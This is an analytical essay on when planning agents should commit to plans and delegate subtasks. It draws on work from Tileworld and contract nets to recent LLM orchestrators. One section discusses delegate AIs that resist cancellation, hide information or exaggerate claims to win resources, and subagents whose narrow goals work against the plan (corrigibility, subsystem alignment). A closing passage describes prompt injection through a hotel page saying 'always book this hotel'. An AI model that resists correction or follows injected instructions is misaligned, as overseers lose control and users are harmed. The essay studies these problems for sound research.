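These results show that a trained agent did better with plans than without them. They are weaker evidence that choosing when to plan is better than following a schedule, because Paglieri and colleagues didn't train a comparable agent to plan at fixed intervals. The untrained 70B model did nearly as well with a plan every four steps, though it needed many more tokens.

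Penalizing the agent for planning had mixed effects. In early trials, penalties for frequent planning, long answers and invalid actions often made agents stop planning. In a later test, a small penalty for every token in a plan made the plans shorter and less frequent but barely affected the score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent may no longer need to write down everything it has worked out.

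### What carries over from Tileworld

The environments make different things difficult:

| Environment | Hidden facts | Changes during the task | Cost of more planning or looking | Cost of a bad commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tileworld (2001 version) | No | Yes | Time steps, while holes disappear | A wasted walk |
| Coin Collector and ALFWorld | Yes | Only through the agent's actions | More model calls | A rejected action |
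| Graph search | Yes | No | More tokens, and more doubling back | Extra moves |
| Crafter | Yes | Yes, but not while the agent thinks | More tokens | Lost steps or lost health |

Reconsidering too often can hurt an agent even when thinking takes no time. In slow Tileworlds with instant planning, the bold agent beat the cautious one, and in Crafter, planning every four steps beat planning at every step. These results are consistent with Sutton and colleagues' theorem that an agent loses nothing by being free to drop a subpolicy at any moment, because the theorem assumes that the agent knows the true value of continuing and of switching. An agent that judges these values unreliably can do better by reconsidering less often. The Tileworld agents simply headed for the nearest hole whenever they deliberated, and a language model's new plan may be worse than its old one.

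Reacting to particular events also helped in both generations of experiments, and it spared agents from reconsidering everything all the time. Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents did better when they noticed that their hole had disappeared. Huang and colleagues' hybrid planner stopped guessing after a failure, which helped it avoid some further failures.

The degrees of commitment in Tileworld and Coin Collector aren't comparable. A bold agent in Tileworld is slow to reopen a choice it has made, whereas an aggressive agent in Coin Collector is quick to make a choice based on a guess. An agent can be both, like someone who guesses the date of a workshop and then refuses to change it. It can also be aggressive without being bold, guessing freely and giving up each guess at the first sign of trouble. So the success of conservative planners in Coin Collector isn't evidence for the cautious agents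 that did badly in Tileworld when planning was slow.

The experiments also measure different effects of committing too late. In Tileworld, holes disappear while the agent deliberates. A conservative agent in Coin Collector makes extra model calls, and an agent that keeps replanning in Crafter writes extra tokens, but neither loses an option by taking longer to think. The workshop agent that waited three weeks and found every hall booked lost its options through delay, as an agent can in Tileworld.

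## Whether a delegated subtask can be changed or cancelled

The workshop agent could avoid losing the halls by putting its delegates to work before the speaker replies. Whether it should depends on what happens to their work if the speaker then names the other date. As before, the right date is worth 100, the agent gives 12 May a probability of 0.6, and waiting for the reply is worth 90. Suppose each delegated subtask that rests on the date costs 10 to redo. If there are n of them, starting at once on 12 May is worth

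0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (100 − 10n) = 100 − 4n.

With one or two such subtasks, the agent should start at once, but with three or more it should wait.

This calculation assumes that every delegate finishes before the agent can stop it. Suppose instead that the delegates work at a steady rate and the reply is equally likely to come at any moment before they finish. An agent that can stop them immediately loses only 5 per subtask on average if the date is wrong, so starting at once is worth 100 − 2n.

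| Subtasks that rest on the date | Start at once, no recall | Start at once, immediate recall | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 98 | 90 |
| 2 | 92 | 96 | 90 |
| 3 | 88 | 94 | 90 |
| 4 | 84 | 92 | 90 |

The agent can also start some subtasks and hold back others. Suppose it can't recall a subtask once it has started, and that 7 of the 10 points it loses by waiting come from a narrower choice of halls and 3 from higher fares. If it starts only the search for a hall, it replaces a sure loss of 7 with an expected loss of 4, and still loses 3 on fares. Its expected total is 93, which is better than starting all three subtasks or none.

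### Announcing, awarding and terminating

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed a way for computers in a network to share out work. Any computer can be a manager, which has a task to hand out, or a contractor, which carries one out, and many are both at once. A task goes through four steps:

1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
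2. Idle computers that meet the conditions rank the task against others they have heard about, and may bid on the one they prefer.
3. The manager awards the task to one or more bidders. It can do this as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives.
4. The contractor does the work and sends a final report. It can also split up the task and announce the pieces, which makes it their manager.

Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that maps road traffic. Managers choose a variety of sensors spread over an area, while each sensor chooses a manager close by. A sensor therefore delays its commitment, collecting announcements until just before the deadline set by the nearest manager it has heard from, and only then bidding.

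After the award, the manager is much freer to back out than the contractor. Bids are binding, so a contractor that wins several tasks has to queue them. Smith considered letting contractors refuse awards, but this would have added at least one message to every transaction. The manager can send a termination message, which ends the contract and any unfinished subcontracts. If the hall delegate has asked a local agent to visit two venues, one message from the workshop agent ends both agents' jobs.

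The manager can also ask for interim reports. The contractor then sends a partial result, suspends the task, and continues only when the manager tells it to. Smith meant this for tasks that produce a series of results, but each pause also gives the manager a chance to stop the work. If every workshop delegate pauses once, halfway through, the average loss from a wrong date falls from 10 to 7.5, and starting three subtasks at once is worth 91. But if each pause reduces the value by 0.5, whichever date turns out to be right, the total drops to 89.5 and the agent should wait instead.

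### Paying to withdraw

Sandholm and Lesser (2001) point out in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that Smith's managers could cancel without compensation because the contractors had no interests of their own, so losing part of their work did not harm them. Earlier systems for self-interested agents, they note, did the opposite and made every contract binding on both sides.

One way to make a binding contract more flexible is to make it depend on events, such as "12 May, unless the speaker names 26 May". Sandholm and Lesser see three difficulties with this. The parties may not foresee every event that matters, there may be too many combinations of events to write down, and a party may lie about an event that only it observes. For example, the workshop agent could tell the hall that the speaker had changed the date when it had really found somewhere cheaper.

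Sandholm and Lesser propose a "leveled commitment" contract, which sets a price for the work and a withdrawal penalty for each side. Either side can leave for any reason by paying its penalty to the other. Very high penalties make the contract binding in practice, and penalties of zero leave both sides uncommitted.

In the main example, a delegator needs a task done and may later find someone else to do it, at a price equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The delegate may receive another offer of work, equally likely to pay anything from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the delegator expects to pay 50 and the delegate expects to earn 55. No binding contract can suit them both, because the delegate wants at least 55 and the delegator will pay at most 50.

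Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, with a withdrawal penalty of 30 for the delegator and 20 for the delegate, and the delegate decides first whether to withdraw. The delegator will withdraw if it finds a price below 22.5, since that price plus the penalty is less than 52.5. The right to withdraw makes a deal possible, because both are now better off than without a contract. On average, the delegator pays about 45.8 and the delegate earns about 61.7.

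It also gives each side a reason to hold out in the hope that the other will leave. Suppose the delegate receives an offer of 80. If it leaves, it keeps 60 after paying the penalty, which is more than the contract price. But there is a 22.5% chance that the delegator will leave instead, and the delegate could then take the 80 and collect 30 as well. Staying is worth

0.225 × (80 + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5 ≈ 65.4,

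so the delegate stays. It leaves only for offers above about 87.0, whereas it would leave for anything above 72.5 if it ignored what the delegator might do.

Holding out can leave both sides worse off. Suppose the delegate has its offer of 80 and the delegator has found someone who would do the task for 40. The delegator won't leave, because 40 plus its penalty of 30 is more than the contract price of 52.5. If the delegate left and paid its penalty of 20, it would keep 60, and the delegator would get the task done for a net 20. Both would be better off than under the contract, but a delegate that is holding out doesn't leave either.

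Sandholm and Lesser prove that leveled contracts can still be worthwhile. For example, suppose one side decides first and there is a limit to what the delegate can be offered. Then, for any binding contract, some leveled contract is better for both sides if the delegator has any chance of finding a price below what the delegate expects to earn elsewhere. The proof concerns a single contract between two parties who know how likely each other's offers are, but the workshop agent has three connected subtasks. If its hall withdraws and no other is free that day, it has to redo the travel and the catering, which costs 20. A penalty of 5 from the hall would cover only a quarter of that, so the agent should ask for a larger penalty or delay the other two subtasks.

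Low penalties let an agent make offers to several parties at once and withdraw from all but one. The workshop agent could reserve a hall for each date and later drop one. If dropping a reservation costs 3, reserving both is better than guessing one date, which has an expected loss of 4. Sandholm and Lesser mention that penalties can also rise over time, which would suit work that becomes harder to undo. Lesser (2011) later considered agents that negotiate over the penalty as well as the price.

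Sometimes an agent can pause a delegated subtask instead of cancelling it. In Telang and colleagues' planning model, the agent that made a promise can suspend it and reactivate it later, and the agent that received the promise can release the other from it. Suspending, reactivating and releasing each cost 1, and cancelling costs 10. Under these assumed costs, a caterer that has to put an order on hold for a week would suspend its promise and later reactivate it, for a total of 2, instead of cancelling.

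### Telling the others

A penalty compensates the other party to a contract, but it doesn't stop a third agent from continuing with work that has become pointless. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) addresses this by extending the single-agent persistent goal to teams. In its example, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this, but that isn't enough to keep them together. If A realises that A doesn't know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops A from driving off. Even if both drivers are considerate, B may pull over with engine trouble and A may conclude that B now knows the way.

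Levesque and colleagues therefore define a "weak goal". Agent x has p as a weak goal with respect to agent y when

[¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)] ∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))] ∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))].

Here ◇ means "eventually", and MB means that x and y mutually believe something, where both believe it, each believes that the other does, and so on. The agent either still wants p, or believes p is true and wants both of them to know it, or believes p is impossible and wants both of them to know that.

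Two agents with a joint persistent goal start out mutually believing that p is false and that both want it to become true. They continue to believe that each has at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that it is impossible, or that their reason for wanting it no longer holds. An agent that privately finds p impossible stops pursuing it but is committed to telling the other. For example, if the hall delegate discovers that every hall is full on 12 May, it has to tell the travel delegate, preferably before the travel delegate buys any tickets.

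An agent also can't give up the goal merely because it suspects its partner has. It can leave when the reason for the goal disappears, and the agents can choose that reason in advance. For the workshop, the reason could be that the speaker is free on 12 May, or that a deadline hasn't passed. A better offer elsewhere doesn't release an agent unless the reason covers it, so this commitment is stricter than a leveled contract.

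The definition assumes that the agents can always reach mutual belief. Jennings notes in *Commitments and conventions* (1993) that this is impossible when messages may get lost. The hall delegate can't be sure its warning arrived, and if the travel delegate acknowledges it, the travel delegate can't be sure the acknowledgement arrived. A working system has to use a weaker requirement, such as a warning and one acknowledgement.

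Jennings also objects that Cohen and Levesque's definition of commitment includes one fixed policy for dropping goals. He treats a commitment as a pledge, and a "convention" as a separate rule for when to review the pledge and whom to tell. A designer can then change the rule to suit the situation.

One of his sample conventions is for agents that can't send many messages. The agent reviews a commitment when it has met the goal, can't meet it, or no longer has a reason to meet it. If it drops an unmet goal, it always tells agents that need the result to do their own work. It tells agents that would have found the result useful only if it has messages to spare. So if the workshop's hall becomes unavailable, the agent must tell the catering delegate, which needs an address. It might not tell a travel delegate that would have used the hall's location to pick nearby hotels but can work without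 it.

Under another convention, a team whose plan fails keeps its objective and first looks for a new plan with the same members. If there isn't one, it looks for a plan with different members, and it gives up the objective only if that fails too. Jennings reports that a system for managing an electricity network used this convention and stayed well coordinated in unpredictable conditions.

He also recommends that agents describe their commitments in only as much detail as others need. If the catering delegate has promised only "lunch for 40 at noon", it can change caterers without telling anyone, but if it has also announced the caterer's name, another delegate may already have sent that caterer directions to the hall.

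### Leaving parts of a shared plan open

A change does less damage if the agents have not yet settled the part of the plan it affects. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, define "SharedPlans", in which a group can be committed to a plan before its members know how they will carry out all of it. In their example, Kate and Dan agree that Kate will make the appetiser for dinner, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make dessert together. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without having chosen a recipe. A group may also not have decided who will do some of the steps.

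The group must agree on at least part of a method, and its members need individual or joint plans for the parts they have settled. Each member must also intend that the whole action and the others' parts succeed. Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending that something happen from intending to do it oneself. For example, Kate intends to make the appetiser, so she has to work out how. She only intends that Dan be able to make the lasagne, so she doesn't have to plan it, but she shouldn't plan to use the one large pan when he needs it.

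If one member can't do their part, the plan becomes less complete and the group fills the gap again. For example, if Dan couldn't find lasagne sheets, the group would replan the main course but not the appetiser. Dan can also contract out a step, such as by getting his son to chop the onions.

The workshop agents could use the same approach by agreeing to hold a workshop in May, dividing up the work, and leaving the date open. If they start with work that doesn't depend on the date, such as asking participants what they eat, n is zero and a change of date wastes no work. But they can't book a hall without a date, and Grosz and Kraus don't fully specify how a group should decide when to settle a detail it has left open. They mainly specify what the members must believe and intend until then.

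### What language-model systems provide

Some recent orchestrators block, meaning they wait for their delegates to return before doing anything else. The lead agent in Anthropic's 2025 research system waits for a whole round of subagents, and the main agent in SAIGE, from 2026, waits for each subagent it creates. If the workshop agent worked like Anthropic's, and the speaker's reply came one minute into a ten-minute round, three delegates would keep working on the wrong date for another nine minutes, and the agent would spend the full 10 on each subtask.

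Neither system has an equivalent of Smith's termination message. Anthropic's subagents also lack the duty to warn one another that a joint persistent goal would give them. They return their findings to the lead agent, so if one discovers that the question rests on a mistake, the others keep searching. This matters more for bookings than for research, where the main loss is wasted tokens.

*ScopeAct*, the phone-operating agent, has explicit rules for handing control back. A large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes the subgoals, each with a completion condition such as "stop when the saved expense is displayed". A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, carries them out by choosing from a list of actions, and can signal that a subgoal is done or that it can't continue. An ordinary program checks each "done" signal, for example by confirming that the cheaper model has entered the required text. The program also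 interrupts the work if the same screens keep appearing, progress stalls, or the cheaper model has taken 12 actions on one subgoal. After an interruption, the large model can revise the current subgoal, rewrite the later ones or end the task. Once all the subgoals are done, the large model checks the result against the user's original instruction.

The test covered 348 tasks on Android phones. With a generous limit on time and actions, *ScopeAct* completed 96.3% of them, compared with 92.8% for the best of ten other systems. Under the benchmark's official limit on actions, it completed 81.0%, compared with 79.3% for the best alternative. With the generous limit, it called its large model 5.3 times per task, while the six strongest competitors that used the same model called it 18.7 to 85.0 times.

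Further tests removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed under the generous limit |
|---|---|
| Full system | 96.3% |
| No automatic interruptions | 95.1% |
| No final check by the large model | 74.4% |
| Task ends at the first interruption | 60.3% |

Being able to hand a subgoal back for repair clearly matters, but the last row compares repair only with giving up, so it doesn't show that these conditions for handing back are the best ones. The automatic interruptions added little because the cheaper model usually requested help itself when it was stuck. It made 296 requests, while the program interrupted it 118 times. Other delegates may request help less often. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, replaced the cheaper model, requests fell from 0.85 to 0.02 per task, and the success rate fell to 89.9%. Qwen3.5-9B may also have chosen worse actions, so the lack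 of requests may not explain the whole drop in success.

The cheaper model's two signals correspond to the two discoveries that a team member must report under a joint persistent goal. An interruption works much like one of Smith's interim reports, because the work stops until new instructions arrive. *ScopeAct* gives the large model no way to recall the cheaper one when something changes elsewhere. After the program accepts a "done" signal, the cheaper model goes straight on to the next subgoal. With four subgoals left, it could take more than 40 actions before the large model checked the task again. The tests couldn't show whether this is a problem, because the user's instruction never changed during a task. *ScopeAct* has no withdrawal penalties, but it doesn't need them because the cheaper model has no other offers.

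A steerable delegate accepts new instructions while it is working. To use one, the delegator must be free to notice that something has changed. Codex's instructions partly provide for this by having the main agent continue its own work while its subagents run. Tomašev and colleagues argue that existing delegation methods adapt poorly to changes and unexpected failures. Their proposed framework lets a delegator monitor a delegate continuously, at intervals, or when particular events occur.

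Steering can't undo an action the delegate has completed. Tomašev and colleagues give financial trades, deleted databases and emails to outsiders as examples of irreversible actions, and recommend stricter limits on a delegate's authority over them. In the workshop, the travel delegate could be free to compare fares but have to ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. Suppose that 2 of the 10 points lost by redoing the travel come from the search and 8 from the ticket. Pausing just before the purchase reduces the loss from a wrong date to 2 points, compared with an average of 5 with immediate recall. But fares can rise during the pause, and avoiding a rise was one reason to delegate early.

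## Whether a delegated subgoal stays subordinate to the plan

A message that cancels a subtask works only if the delegate obeys it. Smith's contractors always obeyed because they had no interests of their own. A delegate that plans for itself might treat the message as an obstacle to its subgoal and try to get around it. In January 2025, the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that a subgoal, properly understood, already includes reasons to abandon it. Other writers expect delegates to resist unless the delegator controls them closely or chooses them very carefully.

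### The cake and the restaurant

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a subgoal comes with unstated constraints against making the agent's other subgoals much harder. Suppose someone cares only about baking one chocolate cake, and has milk, eggs and flour but no cocoa powder. The cake is a terminal goal, which the baker wants for its own sake, and getting cocoa is a subgoal. The baker wouldn't mind if the oven melted after the cake was done. But while getting the cocoa, they mustn't ruin the oven or the eggs, because they still need both to bake the cake.

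In the discussion that followed, one of them described each subgoal as an optimisation problem with constraints of this kind. A simple way to write it, for a delegate working on subgoal i, is

maximise uᵢ(x) subject to Vⱼ(x) ≥ Vⱼ(0) − εⱼ for every other subgoal j.

Here x is what the delegate does, and uᵢ(x) is how well this achieves its own subgoal. Vⱼ(x) is how well the agent can still achieve subgoal j afterwards, Vⱼ(0) is how well it could have done so if the delegate had done nothing, and εⱼ is the loss the agent will accept. Suppose rushing out of the kitchen gets the cocoa two minutes sooner but has a 40% chance of knocking the eggs off the counter. If the baker accepts at most a 5% risk to the eggs, rushing is ruled out.

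Wentworth and Lorell then consider a restaurant whose chef cares only about its long-term success. A customer orders the cake, which makes it a subgoal too, and other chefs are cooking at the same time. A chef who uses some eggs has to put the rest back where the others expect them, or say where they are. Making the cake is therefore constrained by the need to be predictable and keep others informed. Nearly every dish also needs clean plates, counter space and money, so the chef has a reason to leave these free rather than grab them all at the start, as a chef who cared only about the cake might.

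Keeping a delegated subgoal subordinate to the plan looks a lot like what AI researchers call corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let others correct, redirect or stop it. If the customer switches to a lemon tart, a chef who carries on with the chocolate cake occupies the oven and uses up eggs that the tart needs. The constraints rule this out because it makes another subgoal harder.

### What deferral asks of the delegate

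The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order. To protect those orders, the chef has to avoid wasting any ingredient or damaging any tool that one of them might need. If G is the set of subgoals that may still come up, the constraint becomes

V_g(x) ≥ V_g(0) − ε_g for every g in G.

A delegator that postpones a choice makes G larger, so its delegates have to hold back more. Suppose the workshop agent has €3,000 for everything. The speaker's travel will cost €200 by train or €700 by plane, and lunch will cost €400 for sandwiches or €900 for a hot meal. The hall delegate has to leave enough money for whatever the agent might still choose:

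| What the agent has settled | Money the hall delegate must leave | Most it can spend on the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Train and sandwiches | €600 | €2,400 |
| Train only | €1,100 | €1,900 |
| Neither | €1,600 | €1,400 |

Leaving lunch and travel undecided gives the hall delegate €1,000 less to spend. If the halls under €1,400 are all poor, the agent should probably settle lunch and travel first, even if it would have preferred to wait. Considering only the delegator's own options therefore overstates the advantage of waiting.

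Clement and colleagues' factory had a similar trade-off, since servicing could overlap with production only once the production manager had committed to a machine.

The agent can soften the rule by weighting each possibility by its probability. If a hot lunch is only 5% likely, it may not be worth booking a worse hall to keep €500 back for it. But the hall delegate can weight the options only if the agent gives it the probabilities, and an agent that has put off planning lunch may not have them.

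### Parts that obey and agents that might not

The most sceptical commenter in the discussion agrees that a sensible planner would build its parts so that it can abort or change them, just as nobody would want an arm that ignores instructions. But the commenter doubts that this helps with the case that matters, an AI that becomes vastly more powerful than whatever supervises it. The chefs also all want the restaurant to succeed, and agents that know they share a goal tend to coordinate whether or not anyone calls their work a subgoal.

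One of the authors answered that the restraint is part of the subgoal, whichever agent pursues it. Wentworth and Lorell hope to find roughly the same constraints in the subgoals of many different goals. An agent could then respect them without knowing the top-level goal, or even without having one. They suggest an agent with no top-level goal as a safer design for AI. The commenter predicted that such an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for almost anything. The author replied that the constraints would forbid this wherever it interfered with other plans. Nobody has yet written the constraints down, so it's hard to know whether they would.

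They would also have to cover the right plans, because a delegate can be fully subordinate to its delegator's plan and still treat everyone outside it badly. Wentworth and Lorell concede that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. Another commenter added that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

A delegate that shares the plan can protect the rest of the work by checking each action against the final goal, or by keeping to actions that are local and easy to reverse. Checking against the final goal becomes impractical when many delegates act at once. Five delegates with ten possible actions each have 100,000 combinations to check, whereas limiting each delegate's own actions requires only fifty checks.

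The sceptical commenter still expected fixed limits to be either easy to get round or so tight that they would paralyse the agent, since using any eggs leaves fewer for the other chefs. The commenter would prefer an agent that has a rough sense of how reversible its actions should be and stops to ask for help when it might be going beyond that. An agent with no one above it can't ask, which is a serious problem for the idea of dropping the top goal. The problem is less serious for ordinary delegation, because the delegate can ask its delegator.

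### Closing the kitchen to enlarge it

Progress towards a goal isn't always steady. As one commenter pointed out, a restaurant may have to close for building work to fit in more tables, and no chef can cook until it reopens. If it closes for 14 nights and loses 50 dinners a night, it loses 700 dinners, which it makes up in 70 nights by serving ten more each night. A rule against ever making the other chefs' subgoals much harder would forbid the building work.

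So good planning can't consist only of following the constraints, but this seems a weak reason to free delegates from them. The head chef is responsible for the whole restaurant and can suspend the usual limits, but the chef baking the cake shouldn't close the kitchen on their own judgment. The case is harder when only the delegate can see that the plan needs to change. If the hall delegate learns that the hall will lose its licence in April, it has to report this, which is already required under Levesque and colleagues' account of joint goals.

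### Prices instead of fixed limits

A fixed limit on eggs stays the same even though eggs matter more on some days than others. Another commenter suggested replacing such limits with prices. A planner that couldn't work out all the robots' movements together could set internal prices for iron ore, robot time and even permission to make noise, then adjust them until the separate decisions were compatible.

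The idea has a standard mathematical form. Suppose delegate i's choice xᵢ is worth uᵢ(xᵢ) and uses r(xᵢ) of a shared resource, of which there is R in total. Instead of solving

maximise Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ) subject to Σᵢ r(xᵢ) ≤ R,

the planner sets a price λ, and each delegate separately maximises

uᵢ(xᵢ) − λ r(xᵢ).

The price, known as a Lagrange multiplier, measures how much the whole plan would gain from a little more of the resource. *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward* extends this to chains of production, where the price of a product includes the value of whatever later steps make from it.

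Suppose the workshop agent has €2,000 for the hall and lunch. A small hall costs €1,000 and simple lunches cost €400. Upgrading either one costs another €500, so the agent can afford only one upgrade. A larger hall adds 8 units of value to the workshop, and better lunches add 15. If the agent charges its delegates 10 units of value for every extra €500 they spend, the hall delegate turns down the larger hall and the catering delegate takes the better lunches, and neither has to know about the other. If the participants then decide to bring their own food, the agent can lower the price to 5, and the hall delegate will take the larger hall. If the agent had instead told the hall delegate to spend at most €1,100, the delegate would have to keep the small hall until someone remembered to change that limit.

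One author accepted this version and said that hard constraints had mainly served to illustrate the idea. In market terms, their claim would be that many different goals favor similar ways of dividing property rights.

Prices don't settle everything, though. The commenters noted that the usual theorems assume what one agent will pay for something doesn't depend on who else has it. Social networks break this assumption because people want to be wherever the others are, so everyone could end up on either of two platforms. The workshop's date is the same sort of problem, so the agent still has to choose it. Some harms are also hard to price, and it may be easier to stay well away from anything that could damage the agent's reputation than to calculate what the damage would cost.

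The proposal also concerned prices inside a single mind, where, as its author said, no part can hide information from another. Real delegates can hide information from each other. A hall delegate that cares only about getting a grand hall could exaggerate the value of the larger one, and allocating by price would then give it the money.

### A process that keeps fetching coffee

*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, instead starts from the expectation that a subprocess acting as an agent will, by default, keep pursuing its goal after the plan changes. In the essay's example, an agent wants caffeine, decides on coffee, and starts a subprocess to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent decides to have tea. It doesn't want the subprocess to keep pushing for a walk to the coffee shop, or to interfere with other processes to bring that about. The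 essay's reason for expecting this behavior is that an agent predicts possible futures and acts to bring about the one it is aiming for.

The disagreement with Wentworth and Lorell depends partly on what goal the subprocess was given. If its goal is simply to have coffee, it has no reason to stop when the agent switches to tea, since the coffee shop is still open. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent would also continue, because it believes that success is still possible. If the goal is to have coffee as long as that is how the agent will get its caffeine, the subprocess stops as soon as the agent switches. Cohen and Levesque's relative commitments have this form. Wentworth and Lorell think such conditions are a natural part of any real subgoal and need no "special sauce". According to the essay, somebody or some process of selection has to add them.

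One way to keep a delegated subgoal subordinate to the plan is to manage the delegate. The essay lists sandboxes, reports on what the delegate is thinking, off switches, deliberate blind spots and the threat of punishment. Punishment works less well against a delegate that is good at hiding. Suppose the coffee process values coffee at 10 and has a 30% chance of getting it by resisting, so resistance is worth 3. If the agent catches the process half the time, a penalty above 6 deters it. If the agent catches it only one time in ten, the penalty has to be above 30.

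The essay also argues, from the writer's own informal observation, that close management makes delegates weaker. To keep a delegate from taking a few bad actions, the manager has to block many more useful ones, and the delegate's methods then fail too often for it to build on them. One commenter objected that management doesn't have to weaken an agent, since someone who is made to eat well may have more energy for everything else. The writer replied that this works if the restriction suits what the person already wants, but otherwise tends to cause more trouble than it's worth.

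The essay favours an approach based on trust, in which the delegator selects delegates that already value honesty, openness and cooperation, and then leaves them alone. This avoids the restrictions, but the delegator has to be able to tell such delegates from those that behave well only during selection.

Several commenters questioned whether the human mind, from which the essay draws some of its ideas, works like this. One, who had worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for a couple of decades, said that a brain can do only one piece of strategic thinking at a time, so human goals mostly take turns, competing for attention without any planning by one against another. Another described a person trying to save money who felt tempted to buy a pizza quickly, before noticing the price, but a learned association between hurrying and getting the pizza may be enough to explain that.

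The human case is therefore weak evidence that delegates will resist, and also weak evidence that they won't, because software agents can plan at the same time without observing one another. One commenter thought the essay described nearby processes too, but said it matters more for distant ones, such as parts of an agent on Earth and on Mars. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the delegate has to be one that gives up its subgoal without resisting.

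### Subgoals that work against the goal

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a different danger in *Embedded Agency* (2018), under the name "subsystem alignment". An agent that wants to save the world may spend much of its time making money. If it creates a subagent that cares only about money, the two have different goals. The subagent may propose plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more. It can do damage through these plans even if it never resists a recall.

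A delegate told to find the cheapest hall could do the same on a small scale. If it looks at three halls near the station, it will probably return something usable, but if it searches three hundred, the cheapest may well be unheated, lack a step-free entrance and be two hours away by bus. Searching harder makes the result worse because all the extra effort goes into finding a lower price, the only criterion in the brief.

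Wentworth and Lorell could reply that such a delegate is treating saving resources as a terminal goal. That seems right, but it doesn't help the delegator much. An agent that knows the whole plan can easily see the constraints, but a delegate has only its brief. Yan's bird and background clashed even though neither delegate wanted to spoil the other's work. The cake argument is therefore more useful for deciding what a brief should contain than for predicting how a delegate will behave.

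Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent can create subagents by accident. If it searches a large enough range of possible programs for one that works well, it may pick a program that itself pursues a goal. No one wrote a brief for that program in which to include the constraints.

### Subgoals that harden with time

Even a delegate that starts out subordinate may not stay that way. In *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, Richard Ngo compares goals to genes. Later genes evolved to be compatible with earlier ones, so the early genes, though replaceable in principle, are hard to replace without breaking everything that depends on them. Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. People adopt strategies to serve their early values, and these strategies become fixed and give rise to further strategies. On this view, it is more useful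 to ask how easily a goal can be replaced than whether it is terminal.

One objection in the discussion was that many people never grow to love the jobs they do for money. So subgoals don't always harden, and Ngo's comparison doesn't show which ones will. But it does give a delegator a reason to reconsider a doubtful subgoal early, before other work depends on it. It also fits ordinary delegation, where a delegate that has spent a month on a hall has made arrangements that depend on having one.

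Delegates may also create delegates of their own. *Simplifying Corrigibility* discusses the minimum requirements for corrigibility in a 2015 paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The agent should shut down when properly asked, should neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, and should not create new agents that lack these properties. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that the last requirement is unnecessary as part of corrigibility, because designers can deal with subagents better by changing the agent's end goals directly. That may work if the end goals are right, but if they are wrong, the workshop agent could shut down when asked while the three delegates it had hired kept booking.

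### How to find out

These arguments all rest on examples rather than experiments. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' experiment with impossible subgoals, which a model reliably handed back only when it had the relevant facts. Its failures without those facts look more like ignorance than attachment to the subgoals. However, the coffee example involves a subgoal that is still possible but no longer wanted.

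Cancelling a language model's subtask halfway through would be an easy test to run, but the result would be hard to interpret because developers train these models to follow instructions. A model that stopped might be obeying the latest message without regard for the larger plan. Wentworth and Lorell suggest training a system to work with many copies of itself on shared goals and seeing what happens. For a clearer test, researchers could train two groups of agents from scratch in a simulated kitchen. One group would earn rewards only for finishing its own dishes, and the other only for the restaurant's takings over many nights with changing orders. Neither group would encounter a cancelled order during training.

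The experimenters would then cancel an order while a dish was half cooked, and count how many more ingredients the agent used and whether it kept the oven from the others. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the second group should stop cooking and free the oven without having learned a rule about cancellation, and should also leave supplies in good order for dishes it has never seen. If both groups keep cooking, the essay's expectation looks more likely. Repeating the test with more capable agents would address the sceptical commenter's doubt, up to the level of capability the experimenters could safely test.

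The claim about management needs a separate test. The experimenters could give identical agents the same dishes to cook, block some actions for half of them, and vary how many harmless actions the block also removes. If management weakens agents for the reason the essay gives, the loss should grow with the number of harmless actions removed and almost disappear when the block covers only harmful ones.

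## What the timing of commitment gives an overseer to check

An overseer is the person or system responsible for checking an agent and, if necessary, stopping it. Whether or not delegates are correctable by nature, the overseer needs something to check, and what that is depends on when the agent commits.

Suppose a department head oversees the workshop agent. On Monday, the agent could send her a complete plan: reserve the university hall for 12 May, buy the speaker a train ticket and order 40 lunches. She can read it in a minute, strike out anything she dislikes, and later compare the receipts with what she approved. But the speaker hasn't confirmed the date, so she is partly approving a guess. If the agent waits to make each choice until it has the facts, she receives three requests over several weeks, each with a confirmed date and a real price. She can judge these better, but she has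 to stop her other work three times and remember what she has already approved. With ten workshops, she would get 30 requests from various delegates instead of ten plans.

Tomašev and colleagues expect that a person can oversee only so many AI agents, just as a manager can supervise only so many people. They note that reading long records of reasoning and switching between tasks makes errors harder to catch. They think fixed checkpoints suit stable work, but that in uncertain conditions a person should step in when needed. That works only if someone notices the need, and Cognition's small coding model was poor at recognizing when to ask for help.

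### Settling the steps before reading anything untrusted

A plan made in advance can also protect the agent from prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts instructions into a web page, email or document and the language model follows them as if they came from its user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hotel description that includes the words "always book this hotel". An agent that chooses each action after reading the last result, as ReAct does, may follow that instruction.

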